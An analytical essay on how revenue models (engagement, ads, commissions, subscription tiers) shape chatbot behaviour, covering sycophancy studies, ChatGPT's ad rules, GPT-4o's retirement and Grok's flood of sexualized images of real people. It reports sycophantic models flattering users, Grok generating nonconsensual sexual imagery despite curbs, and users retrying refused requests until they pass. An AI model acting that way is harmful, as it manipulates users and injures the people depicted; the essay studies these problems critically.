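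In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots in random order. When asked which one they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants were also more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Still, almost half preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot.

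In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, so they can attribute this small difference to sycophancy. But they scheduled a conversation every other day, so the study can't show whether sycophancy makes people choose to come back.

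The most direct evidence that users actually return is OpenAI's own test of HH, and the public knows the result only from four unnamed employees. OpenAI's most vocal customers disliked the flattery within days of the release, which points the other way, at least for some users.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Getting people to return to a chatbot is harmful only if the additional use is bad for them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT studied this question. The trial had 981 participants, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

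People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialized less. The trial can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use and lonely people may chat more. Testing the effect would require randomly assigning some heavy users a daily limit and comparing them with the rest.

The results still matter for judging what OpenAI tolerated. By March 2025, the company knew that its heaviest users tended to be doing worst, though not whether limiting their use would help them.

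### Sycophancy without an engagement signal

A sycophantic model isn't proof that its developer was chasing engagement. Researchers have often blamed the stage of training in which a model learns from comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by testing three openly documented model families after each stage of training. OLMo 3 was the only one in which later training raised sycophancy on all three tests:

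| Sycophantic responses by OLMo 3 | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Affirms the user when giving personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Even here, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. The largest later increase, in sycophancy about opinions, came in a final training stage that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems. Across all three families, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

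These are small models, and their developers apparently didn't train them on whether users kept chatting or came back, so the study can't show what such training would add to ChatGPT. It does show that a model can become very sycophantic without that training. Yang and colleagues don't conclude that developers are blameless, since developers choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning and benefit when sycophancy increases use.

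*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from several developers and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time. This is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure is steadily making chatbots more flattering. The pressure may still exist, but developers may have offset it by working harder against sycophancy after OpenAI's embarrassment in April 2025.

Sycophancy can also spread from one model to another. Developers often use answers written by an existing model as the preferred examples when training a new one. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), new models became sycophantic when the model that wrote those examples was sycophantic, even though the examples seemed neutral. The same thing happened with seven training methods. A subscription service's model could therefore become sycophantic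 by training on answers from a model that another company had tuned to bring users back, even if the service never looked at its own engagement data.

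## Advertising and sales commissions in chatbot answers

A provider that sells ads can measure how much each conversation earns, as well as whether the user liked it or came back. OpenAI has been able to do this since February 9, 2026, when it began testing ads in ChatGPT. If it used this earnings data to train or select models, the effects could be as hard to spot as those of using thumbs-up ratings.

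Advertising could harm users by changing the answers they get, exploiting what they have confided, or rewarding the provider for keeping them in the chat. The likelihood of each harm depends on how the ads work.

### How ChatGPT's ads work

ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans see ads in a labeled box below the reply. Someone planning a potluck, for example, might see an ad for an enchilada kit under the advice. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company matches ads to the current conversation and, if personalization is on, to past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, not the conversations.

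When several advertisers want the same spot, OpenAI runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to its *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. Usually, in such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.6, and a supermarket bids $4 with a relevance of 0.9. The supermarket wins with a score of 3.6 against 3.0 and pays $3.33 a click. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click.

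Advertisers can also pay by the view. At launch they paid $60 per 1,000 views and had to commit at least $200,000, according to the trade publication PPC Land. At that rate, one view would bring in six cents, enough to cover nearly seven of the short exchanges on Sol priced earlier. But most replies probably carry no ad. In July, SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking ChatGPT ads, collected ChatGPT's replies to 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on 25.94% of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

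The current rules, in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), date from November 20. They keep ads away from content that could embarrass an advertiser, such as sex, hate speech, weapons, gambling and political campaigning. They also keep ads out of conversations about a user's own illness, grief, loneliness or serious money trouble, and out of chats that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A passing mention of one of these subjects doesn't necessarily rule out an ad.

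OpenAI uses signals such as stated age, usual hours of use and topics discussed to predict which account holders are under 18 and so should see no ads. But American advertisers can also reach people who haven't logged in, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*, and OpenAI has no account to check when a child uses ChatGPT that way. OpenAI says it shows logged-out users only ads suitable for all ages. A bill in the US Senate would ban chatbot ads to minors.

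Free users who accept fewer messages to avoid ads now also lose tools such as image generation. Go subscribers had a similar option at launch, according to Axios, but OpenAI's help page now limits it to the Free plan. To avoid ads, Go subscribers must either pay for Plus or switch to the Free plan and accept those limits.

OpenAI expanded the program quickly, announcing pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March and adding Britain, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and Mexico by August 11. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more countries a week later, though most of them would not have personalized ads at first. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

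The ad format also changed. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that represent a business and that users can talk to after clicking an ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October, it announced a test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

### Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic

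Meta's approach is harder for users to notice. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails may later see ads for boots on Instagram, with no indication that the chat prompted them.

According to Ji and colleagues, Google uses both the user's question and the generated answer to choose ads for AI Overviews, and Microsoft uses signals from the conversation to make ads in its Copilot assistant more relevant. Google has been more cautious in public about ads in assistants. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that OpenAI's move into ads felt early and that perhaps OpenAI needed the revenue.

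In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. That would go further than ChatGPT's ads, because the sponsor would be part of the answer.

Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and released a Super Bowl commercial alongside the announcement that seemed to mock OpenAI. Anyone who uses Claude can check whether Anthropic is keeping the promise. Keeping it also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic's main customers are businesses and it has far fewer free users to support.

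### Commissions on purchases

Ads appear below a chatbot's answer, but the company can also earn a commission on a product that the answer itself recommends. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said it would not favor products that people could buy this way. But it also listed the availability of checkout among the factors for ranking different sellers of the same product. A shop that used checkout, and so paid OpenAI a fee, could therefore rank above one that didn't. OpenAI explained that checkout makes buying easier for the user. This is true, but it makes the effect of the fee hard to separate from the effect of convenience.

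Commissions may matter little for now because clicks pay better. If one click in 20 leads to a sale, an advertiser paying $4 a click spends $80 per sale. A 3% commission on a $100 pair of shoes would be $3. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual rate.)

The distinction between advertising and commissions is also fading. According to OpenAI, by the end of August most ad campaigns were either charged by the click or optimized for outcomes such as purchases. Advertisers can report sales to OpenAI, which can then show their ads to people likely to buy. Such an ad works much like a commission, except that the advertiser usually pays for the click rather than the sale.

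Agents that shop for their users would make commissions more of a concern. A person who reads a list of five kettles can compare them, but someone who tells an agent to buy a decent kettle may never learn that a shop that paid no commission had a better one.

### Ads that alter answers

OpenAI says that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape or rank ChatGPT's answers. But advertising could still affect answers indirectly. The ad system uses ChatGPT's replies as well as the user's messages, so a reply that mentions products creates more chances to sell an ad. If a company chose between versions of a model partly by ad revenue, it could end up with a more commercial chatbot even if advertisers had no control over its answers. No public evidence shows that OpenAI chooses models this way.

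Labels on ads would not reveal commercial influence on the chatbot's answers. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an article by dfewer for the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, points out that this influence can take the form of ranking, framing or leaving something out, and calls for independent audits. A basic audit would not be difficult. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same few thousand product questions before and after a brand starts advertising, and count how often it recommends the brand compared with similar brands that never advertised.

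Users probably can't reliably spot ads in chatbot answers themselves. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its answers, and tested versions with no ads, labeled ads and unlabeled ads on 179 people. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and rated the responses with unlabeled ads higher. Once they learned about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive.

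Labeling ads honestly can also reduce trust in a provider. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which a label marking a requested product as advertising made the AI seem less neutral and reduced trust in it. Together, the two experiments suggest that a provider may keep more of its users' trust by hiding ads than by disclosing them, at least until somebody finds out. Unlike Grok's proposed ads, ChatGPT's boxes below the answer avoid most of this problem because users can see where the answer ends.

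### Ads that exploit what users confide

People tell a chatbot much more than they type into a search engine. A search for "meal plans" shows an interest in food, while a conversation about meal plans may also bring up a divorce, a budget and a weight the user is ashamed of. Advertisers value this context. WeightWatchers' cost of gaining a customer through ChatGPT was 15.3% below its benchmark for search ads, according to one of OpenAI's measurement partners (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026)), which shows why a company would pay to advertise near such conversations. The figure is not evidence that WeightWatchers reached anyone in distress, and OpenAI bans ads for diet pills and for health products that exploit concerns about body image.

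OpenAI's placement rules are the main protection here, and outsiders have not tested them properly. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the health-related prompts in its sample, but those prompts were commercial questions rather than personal confessions. It also found that 14.35% of all ads were no more closely related to their own prompt than to a random one. Such poor matching makes precise exploitation of users less likely, at least for now.

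The rules also govern where an ad appears, but how ads are chosen is a concern too. OpenAI says that it may use "select signals" from past chats to choose ads. An ad beside a question about holidays could therefore, in principle, draw on something the user confided a week earlier, and the user would have no obvious way to tell.

Under its April 30 privacy policy, OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares some user information with marketing partners (PPC Land, 2026). According to The Keyword, the shared information consists of cookie and device IDs, and OpenAI turns on marketing cookies by default for free users but not for Plus subscribers. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company does not share conversations with advertisers. Even if that is true, free users give up more privacy than paying ones.

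Some people may confide less in an assistant that carries ads. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants by Zappi, a market research company, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization if their assistant carried ads. Confiding less would protect them but also make the advice worse.

### Ads that reward longer use

OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told advertisers in June that the company was moving from "the attention economy to the intelligence economy", according to AdExchanger. The way OpenAI sells ads gives this claim some support.

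At the launch price of six cents a view, and with ads on about 26% of commercial prompts, a commercial prompt would bring in around 1.6 cents on average. The short exchange costs about 0.9 cents on Sol at list prices. A long late-night conversation about loneliness costs the same per exchange but earns nothing from ads, because the rules prohibit them there. The conversations most likely to involve harmful overuse are therefore among those that earn the least from advertising. Payment by the click strengthens this effect, since people rarely click on product ads during role-play.

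Advertising still gives OpenAI an indirect reason to want frequent visitors, as subscriptions do, because someone who talks to ChatGPT every night is more likely to ask it which laptop to buy. But it gives the company little reason to make any one conversation longer. A companion app that showed ads in every chat and charged advertisers by the view would have more reason to do that.

### Zoë Hitzig's prediction

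Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over the introduction of ads, after two years working on its models and safety guidelines. Hitzig explained why in a New York Times essay, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads*. The essay argues that users told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden motive, and that using this record to sell ads creates a serious risk of manipulation. It doesn't argue that advertising is always wrong. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but later ones not to, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". The essay's main precedent was Facebook, which promised strong privacy protections and then weakened them.

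Ten months is a short test, but OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the launch rules in enough detail to compare them with later ones.

| | February 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see ads | Logged-in American adults | Free and Go users in 89 countries, and some logged-out users |
| Health, legal and financial topics | No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" | Ads allowed unless the conversation is personal or sensitive |
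| Which ad comes first | The most relevant | Depends on relevance and the advertiser's bid |
| Price of avoiding ads on the Free plan | Fewer messages | Fewer messages and fewer tools |
| Plus and Pro | No ads | No ads |
| Influence of ads on answers | None, according to OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI |

The rule in the second row changed first. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, which it called a "more precise approach". It then revised its rules repeatedly. In August it still banned ads for legal services, but licensed American lawyers could advertise by November 20. Search Engine Journal noticed that OpenAI's February announcement still contained the old promise about regulated topics, even though the company had updated the page three times with news about other countries.

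Hitzig was partly right, and sooner than one might have expected. Most of these changes let OpenAI sell more ads in a year when its internal target for ad revenue was reportedly $2.4 billion. But looser rules are not necessarily worse for users. An ad for glasses under a question about lens coatings does little harm. The November rules also mention loneliness and emotional dependence, which the February announcement did not. The two most important promises, about independent answers and private conversations, are still formally in place.

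OpenAI generally replies to such worries by saying that it puts user trust ahead of revenue. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that independent answers and private conversations "will always remain true", so dfewer's complaint that it never committed itself to keeping its principles is not quite fair, although no outsider can enforce that commitment.

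Hitzig points out in the essay that OpenAI was already tuning ChatGPT for engagement and making it more flattering before it carried ads. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the target for daily users both date from 2025. Another objection, then, is that banning ads would not end this behavior if subscriptions and investors' money were enough to produce it.

The objection is strong for flattery and overuse, where advertising adds to an existing pressure. It is much weaker for commercial steering, because OpenAI had almost nothing to gain from nudging a user toward one brand of mattress before advertisers and shops began paying it fees.

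Hitzig also proposed alternatives: using income from business customers to pay for free access, independent bodies with real power over how companies use data, and data cooperatives on a Swiss model. The first would be hard for OpenAI at present because it still loses money, even though businesses already supply half its revenue.

### Two models of how far ads will spread

Whether ads reach most conversations depends partly on how much revenue the provider loses when ads drive customers away. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, an ad is worth showing only if it earns more than the long-term value of an ad-free reply, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

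Suppose an ad earns six cents and a new subscriber is worth $200. If an ad-free reply raises the chance that the user subscribes by more than 0.03 percentage points, the provider should leave the ad out. Competition raises the amount an ad must earn to be worth showing, because annoyed users can switch to another chatbot. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, providers that showed many ads earned more at first but lost users and gained subscribers more slowly, and dropping the ads later did not make up for the damage. In the model, however, seeing many ads also makes users more willing to subscribe to escape them, so a provider can profit from irritating users somewhat.

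In Ji and colleagues' model, ads widen access but make the middle plans worse. Putting more ads in a cheaper plan can let the provider charge more for an ad-free one. Suppose a demanding user values ad-free service at $30 a month and an $8 plan with a few ads at $18. The cheap plan leaves that user $10 better off, so the provider can charge at most $20 for the ad-free plan. If more ads reduce the cheap plan's value to $13, it leaves the user only $5 better off, and the provider can charge up to $25 for the ad-free plan.

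A legal cap on ads reverses this, which helps paying customers. But a complete ban would also end the wider access that ads pay for. In some settings of Ji and colleagues' model, a moderate cap leaves consumers as a whole better off than either no limit or a ban. ChatGPT's Go plan, which costs money and still carries ads, is the kind of plan that the model predicts will suffer.

### Evidence from Facebook

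Ads hardly drive users away from Facebook, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues assume about ads. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American users install a browser extension that recorded their activity for six weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid most ads for some participants and replaced other participants' ads with ones that Facebook had originally shown to other people. Each group had its own control group.

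Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6%, and the effect stayed small over 19 weeks. Few people moved to or from competing networks. If chatbot users tolerate ads as much as Facebook users do, the cutoff in Zhang and colleagues' model is low, competition does little to raise it, and ads will spread to most conversations where OpenAI allows them.

Swapping the ads had a larger effect. People clicked on fewer of them and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook. Good targeting therefore raises both usage and ad income, which gives a provider two reasons to use what it knows about its users. Yet participants demanded about as much money as before to give up Facebook for four weeks, so the time they no longer spent there may not have been worth much to them.

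Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then used the results to simulate different revenue models. Funding Facebook with ads was at least as profitable as charging a subscription and gave users a higher consumer surplus (the value they get from a service minus what they pay for it), because people react much more strongly to prices than to ads. When the simulated users could choose, about 17% paid for an ad-free version, and the overall results hardly changed.

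This is the best evidence that free services with ads can be good for users, and a good reason to hesitate before recommending that everyone pay $20 a month. But the simulations hold the quality of the content constant, so they leave out any harm done if advertising changes what a platform shows people, which is what critics of ads in chatbots fear. Biased advice about a loan also differs from a tolerable ad in a feed, because it may cost the user thousands of dollars without annoying them.

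### Whether advertisers make chatbots safer

Advertisers don't want their brands next to abuse or gore, so in theory they could push a provider to clean up its product, but the record of social media is discouraging. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite their earlier finding that pursuing engagement can lead ad-funded platforms to favor toxic content. In the comparison of 67 networks described earlier, the networks that carried ads banned slightly fewer types of content than those without ads.

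Advertiser boycotts have had mixed results. When large companies pulled their ads from YouTube in 2017 because some had run beside extremist videos, YouTube responded largely by restricting which videos could carry ads. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and cut its moderation staff, many advertisers left, and he said in July 2023 that ad revenue had fallen by about half. The company, now called X, did not return to its old rules, and in 2024 it sued a group of advertisers over the boycott. Grok also posted sexualized pictures of real women on X, despite the company's need for advertisers.

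Advertisers have even less influence over a chatbot, because private chats don't produce embarrassing screenshots of a brand beside a stranger's post. OpenAI also keeps ads away from unsuitable conversations, lets some advertisers exclude particular phrases, and is developing pilots for evaluating brand suitability. These measures protect brands by moving the ads without changing the conversations, so advertisers have less reason to push for changes to the chatbot itself.

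The ad rules could still help users in a way advertisers did not ask for. To keep ads out of chats that show unhealthy emotional dependence, OpenAI needs a system that recognizes such chats as they happen. The same system could trigger a break reminder or a change in ChatGPT's tone. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it doesn't know which users are in trouble.

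## Free and paid tiers: what subscribers can demand and what providers sell

ChatGPT's ads appear only on its two cheapest plans, so people who pay more avoid one possible source of harm. Providers can also limit risky functions to subscribers, which may make those functions safer, because a customer with a card on file is easier to identify and has more to lose by abusing them. The price also keeps out casual users and some children. But once people pay for these functions, the provider loses money if it removes them.

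A paywall can seem to deter abuse more than it does, because charging for almost anything reduces its use. Suppose a million people use a free image editor, and 10,000 of them use it to undress strangers in photos. If the provider starts charging, and 8% of ordinary users pay but 40% of the abusers do, the number of users falls by 92% and the number of abusers by only 60%. Abusers' share of users rises from 1% to nearly 5%. If fear of being identified keeps all but 2% of the abusers from paying, their share instead falls to about 0.25%. A drop in the total number of images is therefore weak evidence of deterrence.

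### Replika's erotic role-play

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports that companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid sell better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content through paid plans. In February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered Replika to suspend its service there, citing risks to children (Insurance Journal, 2025). Replika's developer, Luka, had said that no minors used the app but did nothing to check users' ages.

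That month, Luka removed erotic role-play in Italy and elsewhere. Users who had built relationships around it grieved the change. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the old version.

The cutoff date separated existing customers from new ones, not adults from children, as one would expect from a company worried about cancellations. But Luka could also have thought it unfair to take away something people had already paid for, or been moved by their distress. The Italian order probably explains the timing of the removal better than revenue does, but it doesn't explain why the removal applied worldwide.

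In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million. *AI*, a notice from the EDPB, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, says that Luka had identified no legal basis for processing users' data and that the age check it had since added was still deficient. The fine was for these failures, not for selling erotic role-play to adults.

### GPT-4o for paying users

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period, and old conversations opened in the new model (Willison (2025)). Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. Ticong (2025) reported that the reversal came amid subscription cancellations, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many there were.

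Free users could use only GPT-5 and, once they reached their limit, a smaller version of it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025). So for six months, only paying users had access to GPT-4o, the more flattering model. Altman said at the time that users' attachment to particular models made him uneasy.

Lawyers for victims argued that GPT-4o put engagement ahead of safety, and doctors linked it to psychotic delusions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found dozens of conversations containing delusional claims among 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online. That is a small share, but it can't show how common the problem was because people choose which chats to post.

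OpenAI (2026) wrote that some Plus and Pro subscribers who protested needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company said it had built some of that warmth into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for tone and enthusiasm. It then retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, with 15 days' notice, after Altman had promised "plenty of notice".

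OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates demand, because most users were on the free plan and couldn't choose the model. To Vima, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, noted that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and that they had to select GPT-4o in a submenu for every new chat. If there were 500,000 of them, they made up about 1% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers and paid at least $10 million a month.

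The same report gives another reason, citing people briefed on the decision: OpenAI officials found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer alternatives. If these people are right, OpenAI tolerated a known harm for part of those six months, even though it already had a model it considered safer. It is unclear when officials reached this view. OpenAI also provided some protection by redirecting certain sensitive conversations to a different response, even for paying customers.

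Revenue could explain both why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back when many subscribers were angry and why it retired the model when few still used it. But OpenAI may also have retired it because of growing concern about safety, the cost of running an old model, or the lawsuits, 13 of which a California judge had just consolidated (The Decoder). The revenue explanation is hard to test because it fits whatever the company did, and this case alone doesn't show which reason mattered most.

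According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could keep using GPT-4o through the company's programming interface, where they pay by the token. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described users trying to recreate what they had lost. Someone who rebuilt a companion through the programming interface would have moved from a flat fee to usage-linked pricing and lost the protections built into the ChatGPT app.

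### Adult content on ChatGPT

In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. Companion apps already sold it, and many adults had complained that ChatGPT treated them like children. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was still working toward a version for adults and promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preachy answers.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian article from September, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed that version and no longer had a launch date. ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

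The main worry about an adult mode is that children would get access. OpenAI planned to control access by age, not by price, which makes sense because a parent may be paying for a teenager's $20 subscription. An adult mode would also make mistakes in OpenAI's age prediction more serious. A minor wrongly classified as an adult now gets the standard ChatGPT, but with an adult mode they could also get erotica.

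This case counts against the prediction that providers that depend on subscriptions will allow what paying users demand. OpenAI's consumer revenue comes overwhelmingly from subscriptions and some customers want erotica, yet the company has forgone the income from offering it for at least nine months past its own deadline. It might be protecting its reputation before going public, avoiding lawsuits, or waiting for better age checks. Any of these reasons would have outweighed subscribers' demand, at least for now.

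### Grok's paywall

xAI had promoted Grok's image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the chatbot's public account on X with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images sexualized women.

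That is about 8,300 an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed Grok's posts over 24 hours and found a similar rate of 6,700 an hour, compared with an average of 79 on five leading websites for sexualized deepfakes (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualized images of children in a sample of 20,000 and estimated that there were more than 23,000 in total.

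On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Everyone else saw the message "You can subscribe to unlock these features." The British prime minister's spokesperson said this turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service". In *Masterful Gambit*, 404 Media accused Musk of trying to make money from the abuse.

The argument for the paywall was that X could more easily identify paying users who broke the law. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people could give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender comes too late for the victim. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The paywall also didn't cover the separate Grok app, which still made images for people without a subscription (Arab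 News' *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026)).

Within a week, X gave up at least part of any revenue it had hoped to earn from the function. On January 14 it announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, including for premium subscribers (Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). By then several governments had opened investigations, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores.

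### Whether the limits on Grok worked

Conger and colleagues reported that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. After the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The Grok app and website continued to let people make sexual content in private.

Reuters then had nine reporters test Grok with photographs and a series of prompts (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, sometimes after reporters had said the person pictured did not consent. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

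Revenue models alone do not easily explain those refusals. OpenAI and Meta refused requests that Grok accepted, even though OpenAI sells subscriptions, as xAI does, and Meta runs social networks that carry ads, as X does.

The best evidence about public use after the restrictions comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, and could analyze 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged possible cases, and a researcher checked them by hand. In 1,526 of these 50,041 conversations (3.05%), Grok had complied with a user's request for a sexualized image of a real person. Excluding 57 cases in which users said they were the person pictured lowers this to 2.94%.

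It is tempting to set this beside the January estimates and conclude that the restrictions worked.

| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
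| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations with a request for a sexualized image of a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

The definitions are too different to compare the figures directly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for instance, counted anyone in swimwear, even if the user hadn't asked for a sexualized picture. The fall from 41% or more to 3% is so large that some of it is probably real, but Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the abuse became more or less common. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the paywall from that of the block announced six days later.

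The 1,526 cases in their data came from 839 users, and nine accounts were responsible for 20.3% of them, or about 34 each. X had limited image generation to subscribers by then, so the people making these requests should have been paying customers, and they were posting in public. The threat of identification did not deter them, though it may have deterred others.

X could have stopped those nine by closing their accounts, which would have cost it $72 a month in subscriptions at the $8 a month that St. Clair paid. This was only a sample, so the full number of such accounts is certainly higher, but the loss would still have been trivial for a company of X's size. Fear of losing subscribers therefore doesn't explain well why X left repeat offenders alone.

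Neglect may be a bigger reason that Grok lacked guardrails. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and blames the lack of guardrails on the pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. Attention may have mattered too, since higher engagement would have helped X sell ads and improved investors' view of the company. On January 6, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

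In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform. The European Commission's investigation remained open in early December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

### Whether free users get weaker protection

Free users get less of the product, but it isn't clear that they get less protection. GPT-4o is a counterexample, because ChatGPT subscribers kept access to the model, which OpenAI officials reportedly considered harder to make safe.

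The protections for minors don't depend on payment either. OpenAI offers parental controls on free accounts, and ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, covers every user under 18 whom the company can detect, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. In that version, the chatbot should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. But Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for families, found in October that the promised guardrails weren't working properly (Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

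Usage limits can unintentionally protect free users by restricting how often they can retry a refused request. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues said that many services refuse a request at first but fulfill it if the user presses "retry" enough times. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of getting past a refusal, a user would succeed 41% of the time with five attempts and more than 99% of the time with 50. A plan that sells more messages or images therefore sells more chances to get around the rules, unless the provider counts repeated attempts.

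The limits could also hurt users. In August 2025, a free user who reached the cap continued with a smaller model, possibly in the middle of a conversation about suicide. Smaller models are often worse at following complicated instructions, but that doesn't prove this one handled a crisis worse.

No one seems to have published a test comparing crisis responses on ChatGPT's free and paid plans, so claims that safety is a premium feature there are speculation. A test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could hold the same scripted conversations on a free account, on a free account past its limit and on Plus, and have clinicians judge the replies without knowing which plan they came from. They would need about 435 conversations per group to reliably detect a difference between a 5% and a 10% failure rate.

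### When a safeguard feels like a punishment

In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. Some described harms that a safeguard might have prevented, such as a companion that kept bringing up a sexual fetish despite the user's efforts to stop it. Others said the safeguards themselves were harmful.

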